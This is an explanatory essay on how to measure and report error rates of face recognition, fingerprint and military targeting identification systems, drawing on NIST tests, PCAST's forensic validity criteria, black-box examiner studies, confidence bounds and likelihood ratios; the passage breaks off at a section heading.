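# Reporting error rates of AI identification systems used in irreversible decisions

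## What counts as an error when a machine identifies someone?

Automated identification systems are computer programs that identify people or things recorded by a camera or other sensor. Police forces use them to search for a face from a shop camera or a fingerprint from a crime scene. Border agencies use them to check passports, and armies have begun to use related software to pick out people and buildings to attack. The computer scientist Takeo Kanade built the first fully automatic face recognition system in 1973, according to *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025). Early systems needed careful posing and lighting. Deep neural networks, which learn from large collections of photographs, changed that in the 2010s. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), which covers tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology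 (NIST), reports that error rates on good portraits in 2018 were about a hundredth of those in 2010.

AI identification systems still make errors, and an error can get the wrong person jailed or killed. Anyone about to act on an output would want to know how often such outputs are wrong. But "identify" covers three different tasks, and an error means something different in each.

### Three tasks

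Verification checks a claimed identity. For example, when a traveller presents a passport, a program compares the face at the gate with the photograph on file. Identification starts without a claim. An investigator has an image, print or recording of an unknown person (the probe), and a program compares it with stored records of known people (the gallery). A gallery of wanted people is called a watchlist. Classification assigns a type instead of a name, such as fighter or civilian, or army truck or bus.

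Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines three tasks separately. "Biometric verification" is a one-to-one check, "biometric identification" compares a person with a database, and "biometric categorisation" assigns people to categories. Military software goes beyond the definition of categorisation because it can also use phone signals, satellite images and social media.

*Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002 Performance Metrics*, by Grother, Micheals and Phillips, showed that verifying a claimed identity is equivalent to a watchlist search with a gallery of one. The difference between closed and open identification searches matters more. In a closed search, the person is certain to be in the gallery, and the program only has to rank the records. Such searches are rare in practice; NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) gives the examples of passengers on a cruise ship and dental records after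 an air crash. Police searches are nearly always open, meaning the person may not be in the gallery. A man filmed by a shop camera may never have had a mugshot taken, in which case the correct result is no match.

Face recognition software does not report that a person is missing from the gallery unless somebody configures it to. Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* that every search ranks some face first, whoever is in the probe image. They connect false arrests to searches in which the person sought was never in the gallery, so the top-ranked face is a stranger's. They also note that most academic research tests closed searches, in which the person sought is always in the gallery.

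Classification systems label people or objects without comparing them with a stored record of the individual. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes two that the Israeli military uses. Lavender nominates people as targets, and Gospel locates buildings, bridges, tunnels and other objects. The basis for such a label is less obvious than the basis for a face match. Bruun and Bo (2025) write in *‘Constant care’ must be taken to address bias in military AI* that when fighters wear no uniform, a target profile has to rest on assumptions about how they behave. One of their examples is a profile that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of the enemy, though migrant workers also use them heavily. Another treats any group of armed men as a target, though the men may be hunting or at a celebration. A program could apply such a profile correctly and still misidentify a civilian as a target.

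Counting errors requires ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of the right answer. For a face, the right answer is who was in the picture, but whether someone is a "fighter" is partly a judgement. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* adds a legal complication by stating that a human must decide whether an object is a military objective.

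### From photograph to score

da Hora (2026), in *Frankenstein in the Pipeline*, follows one surveillance image through a typical modern face recognition system. The image starts as about 2 million pixel values. A detector finds the face and marks five landmarks on it. Software then crops and straightens the face into a standard square of 12,544 pixels, and a deep network turns that square into 512 numbers. This list of numbers is a vector, or embedding, and one can think of it as a point in a space with 512 dimensions.

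Training determines what each number in the vector represents, without anyone choosing it. In one method, which Kim and colleagues describe, the network receives three photographs at a time, two of one person and one of somebody else. Training adjusts the network until the vectors for the matching pair are closer together than those for the mismatched pair by a set margin. *Face Identity Unlearning for Retrieval via Embedding Dispersion* (2025) describes a newer method, in which the network must pick the right person from everyone in the training set. The training formula subtracts a fixed amount from the right person's score, so the network must learn to score that person clearly above everyone else. Over many repetitions, the vectors for each person's photographs form a tight cluster, and the clusters move apart. The resulting vector blends scars, expression, age and everything else visible,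 and Kim and colleagues note that it is hard to tell which features produced a match.

To compare two faces, the program measures the angle between their vectors, usually by its cosine:

similarity(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. This similarity score is not a probability, so 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance that the two photographs show one person. The same score can also mean different things in different searches. NIST's *Friction Ridge Image and Features (FRIF) Technology Evaluation (TE)* (2026) tested a fingerprint search program from the Japanese company NEC that uses a different scale. The score needed to hold false positives to 1 search in 1,000 ranged from 435 to 1,670, depending on the kind of prints and the gallery, so a score of 800 would be well above the threshold in one search and far below it in another.

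A system can give the wrong person a high score without malfunctioning. Grother and colleagues found that identical twins very often score above even strict cut-offs. Their faces are alike, and the score measures only likeness. A low score does not rule anyone out, since a poor photograph of the right person also scores low.

The threshold is the cut-off score for declaring a match. In verification, the system accepts a score above the threshold. In a watchlist search, operators set it high, so most searches return nothing and alarms are rare. Investigators often set it to zero instead and ask for a fixed number of candidates, say the 50 best, which a human examiner then reviews. Grother and colleagues point out that with a fixed-length list, 100% of searches for people outside the gallery return somebody.

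The list of candidate faces that the software returns is a set of leads, and the identification happens when an examiner picks a face from it. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), a study of how well people recognise low-resolution faces, counts an examiner's wrong pick as a false positive identification. Anyone reporting an error rate for police use therefore needs to say whether it covers the software's output or the examiner's choice.

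### The two errors

A false positive links a record to the wrong person. A false negative fails to link it to the right one.

In verification, the unit is a single comparison. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that pass as one person, and the false non-match rate is the share of comparisons of one person that fail. In identification, the unit is a whole search:

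- False positive identification rate (FPIR) = searches for people not in the gallery that still return a match ÷ all searches for people not in the gallery.
- False negative identification rate (FNIR) = searches for people in the gallery that fail to return them ÷ all searches for people in the gallery.

Under NIST's definitions, a search that returns five strangers counts once in FPIR, the same as a search that returns one. A software crash counts as a miss in FNIR, just like a low score. If the person sought is in the gallery but the search returns only a stranger, that counts as a false negative and does not affect FPIR, even though the stranger may be arrested.

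False positives become more common as the gallery grows. In a simple model where every comparison carries the same risk, NIST puts the false positive identification rate at roughly the false match rate times the number of people in the gallery. With a false match rate of 1 in 1,000,000, a gallery of 10,000 people gives false positives in about 1 search in 100, and a gallery of 100,000 in about 1 in 10. NIST's *A Tale of Two Errors* suggests that a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 might be a good setting for unlocking a phone. At that setting, if the comparisons err independently, about 63% of searches for people outside a gallery of 10,000 would return somebody. Real search software can be more complicated than a series of separate comparisons, so these figures are only a guide to scale.

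In classification, what counts as a false positive or a false negative depends on what the software is built to detect. In a system that detects fighters, a false positive is a civilian marked as a fighter, and a false negative is a fighter the system misses. Bruun and Bo describe software that checks an area for civilians before an attack, which may fail to detect people in wheelchairs at all if its training data included few of them. In that software, the error that kills civilians is the false negative, so a low false positive rate is reassuring only if the reader knows what counts as a positive.

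A decision can also be wrong when the machine's identification is correct. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger aircraft. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as a civilian airliner, and the crew rejected that output under extreme stress. On that account, a count of machine errors would not include the shootdown.

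### Moving the threshold

Suppose a tester runs 2,000 searches with known answers, half for people in the gallery and half for people not in it. The program returns at most 20 names per search. The counts below are invented.

| Threshold | Searches for people not in the gallery that return a match (of 1,000) | FPIR | Searches for people in the gallery that miss them (of 1,000) | FNIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
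| 0 (always lists 20 names) | 1,000 | 100% | 4 | 0.4% |
| 0.35 | 120 | 12% | 10 | 1% |
| 0.45 | 10 | 1% | 45 | 4.5% |
| 0.55 | 1 | 0.1% | 160 | 16% |

The software is identical in every row. A stricter threshold wrongly matches fewer strangers but misses more of the people sought. Real systems show the same trade-off, though its size varies. In NIST's 2026 fingerprint test, with probes of the four fingers of the left hand, raising the threshold from 489 to 747 cut FPIR from 1% to 0.1% and raised FNIR only from 0.16% to 0.30%. With faces in poor photographs, the same cut in FPIR raises FNIR much more.

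The right row depends on the consequences of each error and who bears them, so it can't be calculated from the scores alone. In practice, the choice may depend on staffing. NIST's 2021 report gives the example of a passport office with 10,000 applications a day and enough staff to review 10 cases an hour in total, and suggests a threshold that gives an FPIR of 0.024. That means up to 240 false alarms a day, which is as many as the office could review in 24 hours. Staff capacity is a sensible basis for setting a passport threshold, but not for deciding how many innocent people to flag for arrest.

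Engineers normally set a threshold by choosing an error rate and finding the score that produces it on a reference set of images. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) sets thresholds this way for each algorithm, at false match rates from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000,000. Each threshold holds for that software and that reference set. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) calls thresholding "simple but brittle" because the best threshold depends on the software, the operating conditions and the population, and operators have to work it out again for each deployment.

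### Why "99% accurate" says so little

The invented program above could be labelled "99% accurate" at either of two thresholds. At 0.35, it finds 99% of the people who are in the gallery but also flags 12% of those who are not. At 0.45, it correctly returns nothing for 99% of the people outside the gallery but misses 4.5% of those inside. Even a camera that never raises an alarm is right 99% of the time if 1 passer-by in 100 is on a watchlist.

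So the claim should include the type of error, the threshold, and the test material. In the 2018 tests that Grother and colleagues report, one NEC algorithm, set to a false positive identification rate of 1%, missed 0.4% of people when the images were mugshots and 38% when they were "wild" photographs by journalists and amateurs. A salesman in 2018 could truthfully have quoted the mugshot result to a police force whose probe images looked like the wild ones. Those numbers are old, and current programs need their own.

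Percentages close to 100 can also mislead. A fall in the hit rate from 98.5% to 97% looks trivial but doubles the misses, so NIST prefers to publish miss rates. Even together, the false positive and false negative identification rates (FPIR and FNIR) do not give the chance that a particular match is wrong, because that chance also depends on how often the person sought is among those searched.

### Decisions that cannot be undone

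Many identification errors are easy to fix. If a phone fails to recognize its owner, the owner can type a password instead. Decisions to detain or kill someone are irreversible, in that nobody can fully undo the harm if the identification was wrong. People released from detention don't get back the weeks they spent in a cell or, often, the jobs they lost meanwhile. When the ICRC asks states for legal reviews of military AI, it likewise includes both systems that affect the use of weapons and systems that support detention.

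A mistaken identification that leads to custody or killing may also never be discovered, which matters more for anyone trying to count errors. To count the mistake, somebody has to find out who was really in the photograph, or what the person in the targeted house really did. The people best placed to find out have already acted on the belief that the identification was right, and they may see little reason to check.

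A person wrongly arrested, unlike one wrongly killed, can contest the identification by producing an alibi, demanding a better photograph, or pointing to a tattoo that the man on the video lacks. da Hora argues that face recognition gives people no way to contest how it turned them into numbers, and concludes that institutions should abandon the method. The first point seems right about the numbers themselves, which hardly anyone could dispute one by one, but a prisoner can still contest the identification if someone discloses that a match played a part. Relatives or investigators may try to do the same for the dead, usually without access to the data behind the decision. If nobody succeeds, a civilian killed as a fighter may stay in the records as a fighter. Error rates that count only the mistakes that surfaced are therefore likely to be too low for arrests, and probably even further below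 the true rate for attacks.

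## What evidence does forensic science demand that an identification method works?

Counting only the errors that surface has misled forensic experts before. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified in a US case that the bureau made one error in every 11 million cases, because it knew of one mistake among the 11 million identifications it had made over 11 years. In *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists and engineers who advised Barack Obama, objected that the witness had simply assumed every error had come to light. PCAST argued that casework cannot supply an error rate, because nobody knows the right answers in casework. Only tests with known answers can supply one, and several forensic methods had helped to convict people for decades without proper tests of this kind.

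### Hair and bitemarks

DNA testing reached the courts in the late 1980s and provided an independent check on older forensic methods. By 2016 it had cleared 342 convicted people. In many of those cases, a forensic expert had wrongly told the jury that hairs, bullets, bitemarks or shoe prints tied the defendant to the crime with great certainty.

Hair examiners compared two hairs under a microscope and judged whether they could have come from the same person. In 2002 FBI scientists tested the DNA of 170 samples from old cases. Examiners had called the hairs indistinguishable in 80 of those samples, and in 9 of the 80 (11%) the DNA came from different people. That 11% is the share of matches that were wrong, not the false positive rate, which would require knowing how many hairs from different people the examiners had compared in total. The FBI and the Justice Department later reviewed what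 examiners had said in court. The first results, released in 2015, showed scientifically invalid testimony in more than 95% of the cases where prosecutors had used hair evidence against a defendant at trial.

A statistic used to support bitemark comparison relied on an unchecked assumption that features of a bite vary independently of each other. In 1984 researchers measured 12 features of 397 bites in wax and, using this assumption, calculated that the chance of two bites agreeing on all 12 was less than one in six trillion. In 2010 another team compared scans of 344 dental casts. Under the independence assumption, the chance of finding even one five-tooth match in the collection was less than one in a million, but the team found 32.

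Skin also stretches, so even unique teeth may not leave a unique mark. In another 2010 experiment, researchers bit live pigs with a machine fitted with the teeth of persons A, B and D. The examiners received casts of A, B and C, and could answer "none of the above". When D had made the bite, board-certified examiners attributed it to A, B or C 17% of the time. D is like a person who is not in the gallery in a face search. In a further study, 38 certified examiners looked at photographs of 100 injuries and judged whether there was enough evidence to say if each injury was a human bite. They agreed unanimously on only 4 of the 100.

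### PCAST's tests

PCAST divided the question of whether a method works into two parts. The first, foundational validity, concerns the method in general. Studies must show that it is repeatable (the same examiner reaches the same result on the same samples), reproducible (different examiners reach the same result) and accurate. They must measure all three, and the measured levels must suit the intended use. For accuracy, PCAST wants both the false positive rate and the sensitivity, which is the share of same-source pairs that the method correctly matches. It suggests that the false positive rate should certainly be below 5%, and perhaps far below, depending on the consequences of the answer.

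Validity as applied concerns the case at hand. Fingerprint comparison may work in general, but a particular examiner may be bad at it, or the print may be too smudged. PCAST therefore asks for evidence that the examiner has passed realistic tests, and for notes that let others review the work. The examiner should also show that the samples in the validation studies resemble the evidence in the case.

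Both parts depend on error rates measured under casework conditions. If police will use a method on partial, distorted prints, an error rate for clean scanned prints is irrelevant. The people in the test should resemble the people in real cases too. PCAST adds several rules about conduct:

- Neither the examiners nor anyone they deal with may know the answers.
- The researchers must fix their analysis in advance.
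- The people running the study should have no stake in the result.
- Other scientists should be able to see the data.
- More than one group should reach similar results.

By these standards, PCAST accepted fingerprint comparison and DNA analysis of samples from one person or a simple mixture of two. It rejected bitemark analysis, hair comparison and the matching of shoe prints to individual shoes. Firearms comparison fell short because only one well-designed study existed. PCAST was writing about expert testimony in court and expressly excluded the use of these methods in investigations, where most arrests happen. Applying its standards to an arrest or an airstrike therefore goes beyond what it claimed, but seems justified because a match with an unknown error rate is no more informative to a police officer than to a juror. How low the error rate must be may well differ between these uses.

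### A black-box study, step by step

When a method relies on human judgement, nobody can inspect the steps inside the examiner's head, so a black-box study ignores them and counts right and wrong answers. The best-known example is *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011). The FBI paid for the study and helped to run it after wrongly linking an American lawyer, Brandon Mayfield, to a print from the 2004 Madrid train bombings.

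1. The researchers collected prints whose source they knew. They had 356 latent prints (the kind people leave behind by accident, which serve as probes) from 165 fingers of 21 people, and 484 prints taken on purpose from known people, some of them of poor quality.
2. They combined these into 744 pairs. In 520 pairs both prints came from the same finger, and in 224 they did not. To make the second group difficult, they searched an FBI database of 58 million people for prints that looked like the latent ones.
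3. They gave each of 169 examiners about 100 pairs, assigned at random, in a fixed order with no going back.
4. Each examiner first saw the latent print alone and decided whether it was good enough to use. If it was, the known print appeared, and the examiner answered "identification", "exclusion" or "inconclusive".
5. The researchers compared the answers with the ground truth.

An average of 23 examiners saw each pair, so the researchers could also check whether different people made the same mistakes.

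### What the studies found

In 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, examiners made 6 false identifications, a false positive rate of 0.1%. False exclusions were far more common, occurring in 7.5% of comparisons of prints from the same finger. Although 85% of the examiners made at least one false exclusion, 65% said they were not aware of ever having made one since their training, so they had evidently not learned from years of experience how often they were wrong.

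PCAST knew of one other well-designed fingerprint study, by the Miami-Dade police in 2014. It had 42 false positives in 995 conclusive comparisons, or 4.2%, about 25 times the 2011 study's rate of 0.17%. The Miami-Dade researchers thought that 35 of the 42 were clerical errors, which can also put the wrong person in jail in a real case. Without those 35, the rate falls to 0.7%. PCAST refused to drop them because researchers should not discard errors after seeing the results.

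The FBI has since replaced its database with a larger one, which could be expected to find closer look-alikes. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2022 test that used the larger database. In that test, 156 examiners gave 14,224 responses, and four-fifths of the pairs assigned to each examiner did not match.

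| Response | Prints from the same finger | Prints from different fingers |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% (wrong) |
| Exclusion | 4.2% (wrong) | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Latent print of no value | 15.8% | 17.2% |

These rates are shares of all responses, including those where the examiner judged the latent print unusable, so they are not directly comparable with the 2011 rates. Among conclusive answers, about 0.3% of those comparing prints from different fingers were false identifications, and about 6% of those comparing prints from the same finger were false exclusions. Hicklin and colleagues found no sign that the larger database had raised the rate of false identifications.

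For firearms, PCAST relied on a study by the Ames Laboratory, a US government laboratory with no ties to the police. The researchers fired 25 new pistols of one model and gave each of 218 examiners 15 problems. Each problem was to decide whether a fired cartridge case came from the same gun as three test shots. In comparisons involving different guns, examiners reached 1,443 conclusions, of which 22, or 1 in 66, were false matches. PCAST calculated that the true rate could be as high as 1 in 46.

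Laboratories often have a second examiner check an identification. The Justice Department suggested to PCAST that the error rates could then be multiplied, so that two examiners who each err 1 time in 100 would both err only 1 time in 10,000. That holds only if their errors are unrelated. In the 2011 study, no two examiners made the same false identification, but many examiners wrongly decided that certain pairs of prints from the same finger came from different fingers. If errors had been unrelated, two examiners would both have wrongly excluded a matching pair about 0.56% of the time (7.5% of 7.5%). The estimate from the study's data was 0.85%.

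### What zero errors can prove

The "1 in 46" for firearms is an upper confidence bound on the error rate. Any test has a limited number of trials, so the measured rate may be lower than the true rate by chance. The upper bound shows how high the true rate could reasonably be.

The calculation is easiest when a test produces no errors at all. Suppose a method has a true error rate p, and a tester runs n independent trials. The chance of getting one trial right is 1 − p, so the chance of getting all n right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

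(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

| Trials without an error | 3/n | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 25 | 12% | 11% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.0998% |

A test of 300 trials without an error cannot exclude an error rate of about 1%, because a system that wrongly matches 1 stranger in 100 would make no errors in such a test about 1 time in 20. A vendor needs about 3,000 trials without an error to claim fewer than 1 error in 1,000.

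When a test produces some errors, the same reasoning applies with a longer formula. The upper bound is the error rate at which that many errors or fewer would occur only 5% of the time. For the 2011 fingerprint study, 6 errors in 3,628 conclusive comparisons give a best estimate of 1 in 604 and an upper bound of 1 in 306. PCAST wants juries to hear the upper bound because underestimating the false positive rate is more dangerous than overestimating it.

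The formula assumes that the trials are independent, which they often are not. In a British exercise published in 1996, 130 experienced examiners compared a print from a dimpled beer mug with a print from someone else, and none declared a match. Putting n = 130 into the formula gives an upper bound of 2.3%. But all 130 trials used the same pair of prints, so they are very little help in predicting how examiners would do on other pairs. A report that gives a confidence bound should also include the number of different people and images in the trials.

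### How to count "inconclusive"

Many answers in these studies are "inconclusive", and researchers disagree about how to treat them. In the Ames study, examiners made 2,178 comparisons between different guns. They correctly excluded the gun 1,421 times, wrongly matched it 22 times and answered "inconclusive" 735 times.

| Treatment of the 735 inconclusive answers | Calculation | False positive rate |
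|---|---|---|
| Count them as correct | 22 ÷ 2,178 | 1.0% |
| Leave them out | 22 ÷ 1,443 | 1.5% |
| Count them as errors | 757 ÷ 2,178 | 34.8% |

The difference can be even larger. *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (Luby and Kadane, 2025) rescored the 2011 fingerprint data in the same three ways, using a slightly wider set of comparisons, and got error rates of 0.1%, 0.2% and 21%.

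Studies of forensic error rates have usually counted inconclusive answers as correct, which gives the lowest rate. PCAST leaves them out, because evidence against a defendant normally comes from an examiner who reached a conclusion. In its hypothetical example, a method gives 990 inconclusive answers and 10 false matches in 1,000 trials. Counting the inconclusive answers as correct would produce an error rate of 1%, even though the method was wrong every time it reached a conclusion.

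Leaving inconclusive answers out of the error rate can also produce strange results. The FBI does not let its firearms examiners exclude a gun based on fine marks unless they have a gun of the same make and model in hand, and other laboratories may have similar rules. Luby and Kadane looked at a large 2023 study of bullets and singled out the examiners who never made such exclusions. When bullets came from different guns, the only conclusions these examiners reached were false identifications. Their false positive rate is 0.4% if inconclusive answers are counted as correct and 100% if they are left out.

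Other researchers treat inconclusive answers as potential errors. An examiner who is afraid of making a mistake in a test can answer "inconclusive" to anything difficult and get a perfect score, then give definite answers more readily in real cases. An inconclusive answer looks like the examiner's failure if most colleagues solved the same pair of prints without trouble, but if nobody could solve it, the print was probably too poor.

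Luby and Kadane try to separate these cases by looking at the whole pattern of answers. They measure how much the rate of inconclusive answers varies from one examiner to another and from one test item to another, then calculate

share due to examiners = variance between examiners ÷ (variance between examiners + variance between items)

For fingerprints from different fingers, the share of inconclusive answers attributed to examiners rather than items was 15.5%, so the quality of the prints explains most of them. For bullets from different guns, the share was 74% among examiners who did make exclusions, which suggests that the answer depended heavily on the examiner. However, if every examiner avoids deciding on the same solvable item, the calculation wrongly attributes their inconclusive answers to the item.

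PCAST's choice seems the most useful for someone deciding whether to arrest a suspect on a reported match, because an inconclusive answer would not have accused anybody. The third figure still matters to anyone buying or funding the method, because it shows how often examiners fail to exclude an innocent source. The simplest solution is to publish the raw counts so that readers can calculate all three figures.

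### Who takes the test, and how hard it is

Most participants in the 2011 study were volunteers, and 83% held a professional certificate. The researchers could not have drawn a random sample because no list of all US fingerprint examiners existed. PCAST warns that better examiners are more likely to volunteer, and that people behave differently when they know they are being tested. It would prefer that laboratories slip test samples into ordinary work without telling anyone, as US airport security does with fake weapons in luggage. However, it accepted in 2016 that this was not yet realistic everywhere.

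A single participant can change a study's error rate substantially. In the 2022 study, one examiner made most of the false identifications. Without that person, the published rate would have been less than half as high. It is hard to say whether such examiners are rare or whether every large police force employs one.

To and Cuellar (2026) explain in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* that not all participants in the 2022 study finished. The 156 examiners should have produced 15,600 responses, but about 9% are missing. Responses are missing at about the same rate for matching and non-matching pairs, which is mildly reassuring. But false identifications are so rare that a few missing ones would matter. If 1 in 50 of the roughly 1,090 missing responses on non-matching pairs would have been a false identification, the number of false identifications would roughly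 double.

Tests can also be too easy. The president of the leading US company that sells proficiency tests to crime laboratories said publicly that "easy tests are favored by the community." In firearms research, many older studies gave examiners a set of bullets and a set of guns and guaranteed, in effect, that every bullet came from a gun in the set. An examiner could then score well by picking the closest match each time. Four such studies that PCAST examined had 2 wrong matches in 10,230 answers. The Ames study, where the right gun might be absent, had 22 in 1,443 conclusions. Answers and conclusions are not quite the same unit, but the gap is far too big for that difference to explain. Academic face recognition tests have the same flaw when the person sought is always in the gallery.

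The 2011 fingerprint study, by contrast, deliberately used difficult pairs, so its error rates may be too high for everyday comparisons. Its false identifications involved five latent prints, four of which came from galvanized metal treated with glue fumes and light grey powder, although only 18% of the latent prints in non-matching pairs were of this kind. The average false identification rate of 0.1% is therefore probably too low for prints from such surfaces and too high for others.

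### Objections to PCAST

Many practitioners and prosecutors disliked the report. On the day it was published, the Justice Department said it had overlooked numerous studies that seemed to meet PCAST's own criteria. PCAST (2017) responded in an addendum that it had asked for the missing studies, received replies from 26 parties and considered more than 400 papers, most of which it had already seen. PCAST clearly had the stronger case on this point, since the Justice Department told it in late December 2016 that there were no further studies to consider.

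Other critics said that a method can be shown to work without black-box tests. They pointed to research on how much fingerprints or hairs vary, to examiners' long experience, and to training and accreditation. PCAST replied that these are all valuable but do not show how often examiners are wrong, and that no critic had proposed another way to find out. A committee of hair specialists conceded that their method's error rate was unknown, which was PCAST's objection, but said that this did not make the field "any less scientific".

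Fingerprint specialists compared their work to medicine, where doctors often rely on experience when good studies are lacking. PCAST answered that doctors act with the patient's consent and for the patient's benefit. People who are arrested or attacked because of an identification have not consented to it, so PCAST's answer applies at least as strongly in those cases.

The same specialists worried that black-box studies would use up the money for research into how examiners reach their decisions, and so delay the move to more objective methods. PCAST largely agreed for methods that had already passed. It thought further black-box studies of fingerprints would be less valuable than work on automated comparison. For methods that had not passed, it considered testing necessary unless the field developed an objective method to replace the subjective one.

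Firearms specialists defended the older studies by saying that real examiners do sort sets of bullets from a crime scene. PCAST replied that the question in court is whether a bullet came from one particular gun, and that studies that always included the right gun gave very different error rates from the Ames study.

The national association of US prosecutors, NDAA (2016), accused PCAST of breaking its own rule by demanding independent studies when several of its own members were, in the association's view, far from independent. That may be a reason to read the report critically, but it does not change the error counts, which came from other people's studies. A better complaint is that PCAST applied its rules unevenly. It passed fingerprint analysis based on two studies whose results differed by a factor of 25. FBI scientists helped to run one, and a police department ran the other. Yet PCAST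 failed firearms analysis, where the only good study came from an independent laboratory. A pass or fail verdict may be too crude. *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* (2025) treats validity as a matter of degree, which fits the fingerprint evidence better.

### When the examiner is software

PCAST calls a method objective if its steps are so well defined that a machine, or a person using little or no judgement, could carry them out. Researchers can test each step of such a method separately. Face recognition software seems to meet this definition, because it runs without human judgement until it returns its candidates. However, its main step is a deep network that turns a face into 512 numbers, and nobody can say what those numbers should have been, so in practice testers have to treat the program as a black box, as they would a human examiner.

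Software is in some ways easier to test than human examiners. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues retested 72 examiners on some of the same pairs after about seven months (*Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, 2012). The examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions, and most of the changed answers became inconclusive. A program normally gives the same score when the same version compares the same two images with the same settings. It also does not get tired or try harder because it is being tested. Testers can give it millions of pairs, whereas each examiner in the 2011 study saw only about 33 non-matching ones. An examiner who made no false identifications in 33 attempts could still have an error rate of almost 9%.

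A repeatable method can still be inaccurate. A program that wrongly matches two photographs will match them every time, so running it again doesn't check the result. If two police forces use the same software and get the same name, their results count as one piece of evidence. A large number of test comparisons can also mislead. A thousand people can be paired in 499,500 ways, but these pairs are not independent trials, because each face appears in 999 of them. Someone with a very common type of face could cause many of the false matches.

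PCAST found some of these problems in software that works out whose DNA is present in a complicated mixture. In a murder case in New York State, two competing programs gave conflicting results on whether a sample contained a tiny amount of the defendant's DNA. PCAST then met the developers, one of whom argued that testing was unnecessary because the mathematics of his program's likelihood ratio, a measure of the strength of evidence, made it impossible to implicate the wrong person. PCAST was not persuaded, because the mathematics relied on assumptions about DNA samples that might be false. It accepted the leading programs only for mixtures of up to three people in which the person of interest contributed at least 20% of the DNA, since those were the samples that published studies had covered. It also noted that the developers themselves had carried out most of those studies.

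A human examiner changes slowly, but a software vendor can replace the whole network overnight and keep the product's name. The new version may well be better on average, but it may make different mistakes. Its scores may also mean something different, so that the old threshold no longer produces the old false positive rate. In PCAST's terms, the new version is like a different examiner who has not yet been tested. An error rate for software should therefore come with a version number and settings, and the police or army using the software should be able to show that their version and settings match.

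Test images that were also used to train the network are perhaps the hardest problem. PCAST insists that examiners must not know the answers. If the people in a face recognition test were also in the training set, the network has already been trained to tell them apart and will probably do better than it would on strangers. Even the developer may not know who is in a very large collection of photographs from the internet. Running more trials does not help, because even a million comparisons of people from the training set are weak evidence of how well the network does on strangers.

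PCAST wants data from validation studies to be available to other scientists, and questions from proficiency tests to be published afterwards. This is good practice with human examiners, who are unlikely to memorise thousands of prints. But once test photographs are public, any developer can train the next version of a system on them, deliberately or not. Testers can prevent this by keeping the images secret, although outsiders then cannot check whether the images were realistic or the answers correct. A reasonable compromise is for an independent laboratory to hold the images, let other scientists inspect them on site, and replace them regularly.

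## How does a similarity score become a statement of evidential strength?

The error rates from black-box studies are averages over many comparisons, but a police officer with a suspect usually has one comparison and one score. If software gives a shop-camera still and the suspect's photograph a score of 0.70, the officer needs to know how strongly that score points to the suspect. Forensic scientists express this strength as a likelihood ratio.

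### The likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio (LR) compares how probable the evidence is under two competing explanations. For two face images,

LR = probability of the evidence if they show the same person ÷ probability of the evidence if they show different people

A ratio of 1,000 means that the evidence is 1,000 times more probable if the images show one person than if they show two different people. A ratio of 1 supports neither possibility, and a ratio of 1/1,000 supports two different people as strongly as 1,000 supports one. The ratio alone does not give the chance that the suspect is the man on the video, because that chance also depends on the prior odds, meaning how likely he was to be that man before anyone compared the faces.

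The second explanation needs to be more specific, because "different people" could mean many things. In *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison*, Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues (2021) ask examiners to state the relevant population, which is the group the unknown person would have come from if he were not the suspect. This may be a large group or a single other person. Suppose the defence claims that the suspect's identical twin robbed the shop. The same pair of images might give a ratio of 1,000 if the alternative is a random man, but about 1 if the alternative is the twin.

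### From score to ratio

The usual calculation has four steps:

1. Collect pairs of images with known answers that resemble the case. If the probe is a CCTV still and the suspect's picture is a mugshot, each pair should contain one of each.
2. Run the software on the same-person pairs and the different-person pairs, and record the scores.
3. Fit a curve to each set of scores to show how common each score is.
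4. Read off the height of both curves at the score from the case, and divide the first by the second.

The height of such a curve is a probability density. A density is not a probability and can be greater than 1, but dividing one density by another gives a valid likelihood ratio. In this invented example, the score is 0.70 in both rows:

| Pairs used to fit the curves | Density, same person | Density, different people | Likelihood ratio |
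|---|---|---|---|
| Good portraits | 2.0 | 0.002 | 1,000 |
| Poor CCTV stills and mugshots | 0.8 | 0.04 | 20 |

With poor stills, two images of the same person reach a score of 0.70 less often than with portraits, and images of strangers reach it 20 times as often. The second effect is known from real systems. In *Improving the evidential value of low-quality face images*, Ribeiro, Neves and colleagues (2024) note that strangers' scores extend to higher values when an image is poor. An examiner who used the portrait curves for a CCTV case would overstate the evidence by a factor of 50.

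A similarity score also does not account for how common a face is. Two images may look alike because they show the same man or two men with ordinary faces. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore use a statistical model that accounts for both similarity and typicality (how usual the features are in the relevant population). Morrison (2021), in *In the context of forensic casework, are there meaningful metrics*, argues that scores based on similarity alone cannot give meaningful likelihood ratios. Many face studies still use such scores. The review *Automated face recognition in forensic science* suggests accounting for typicality through the choice of comparison images instead.

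### Whose images to compare
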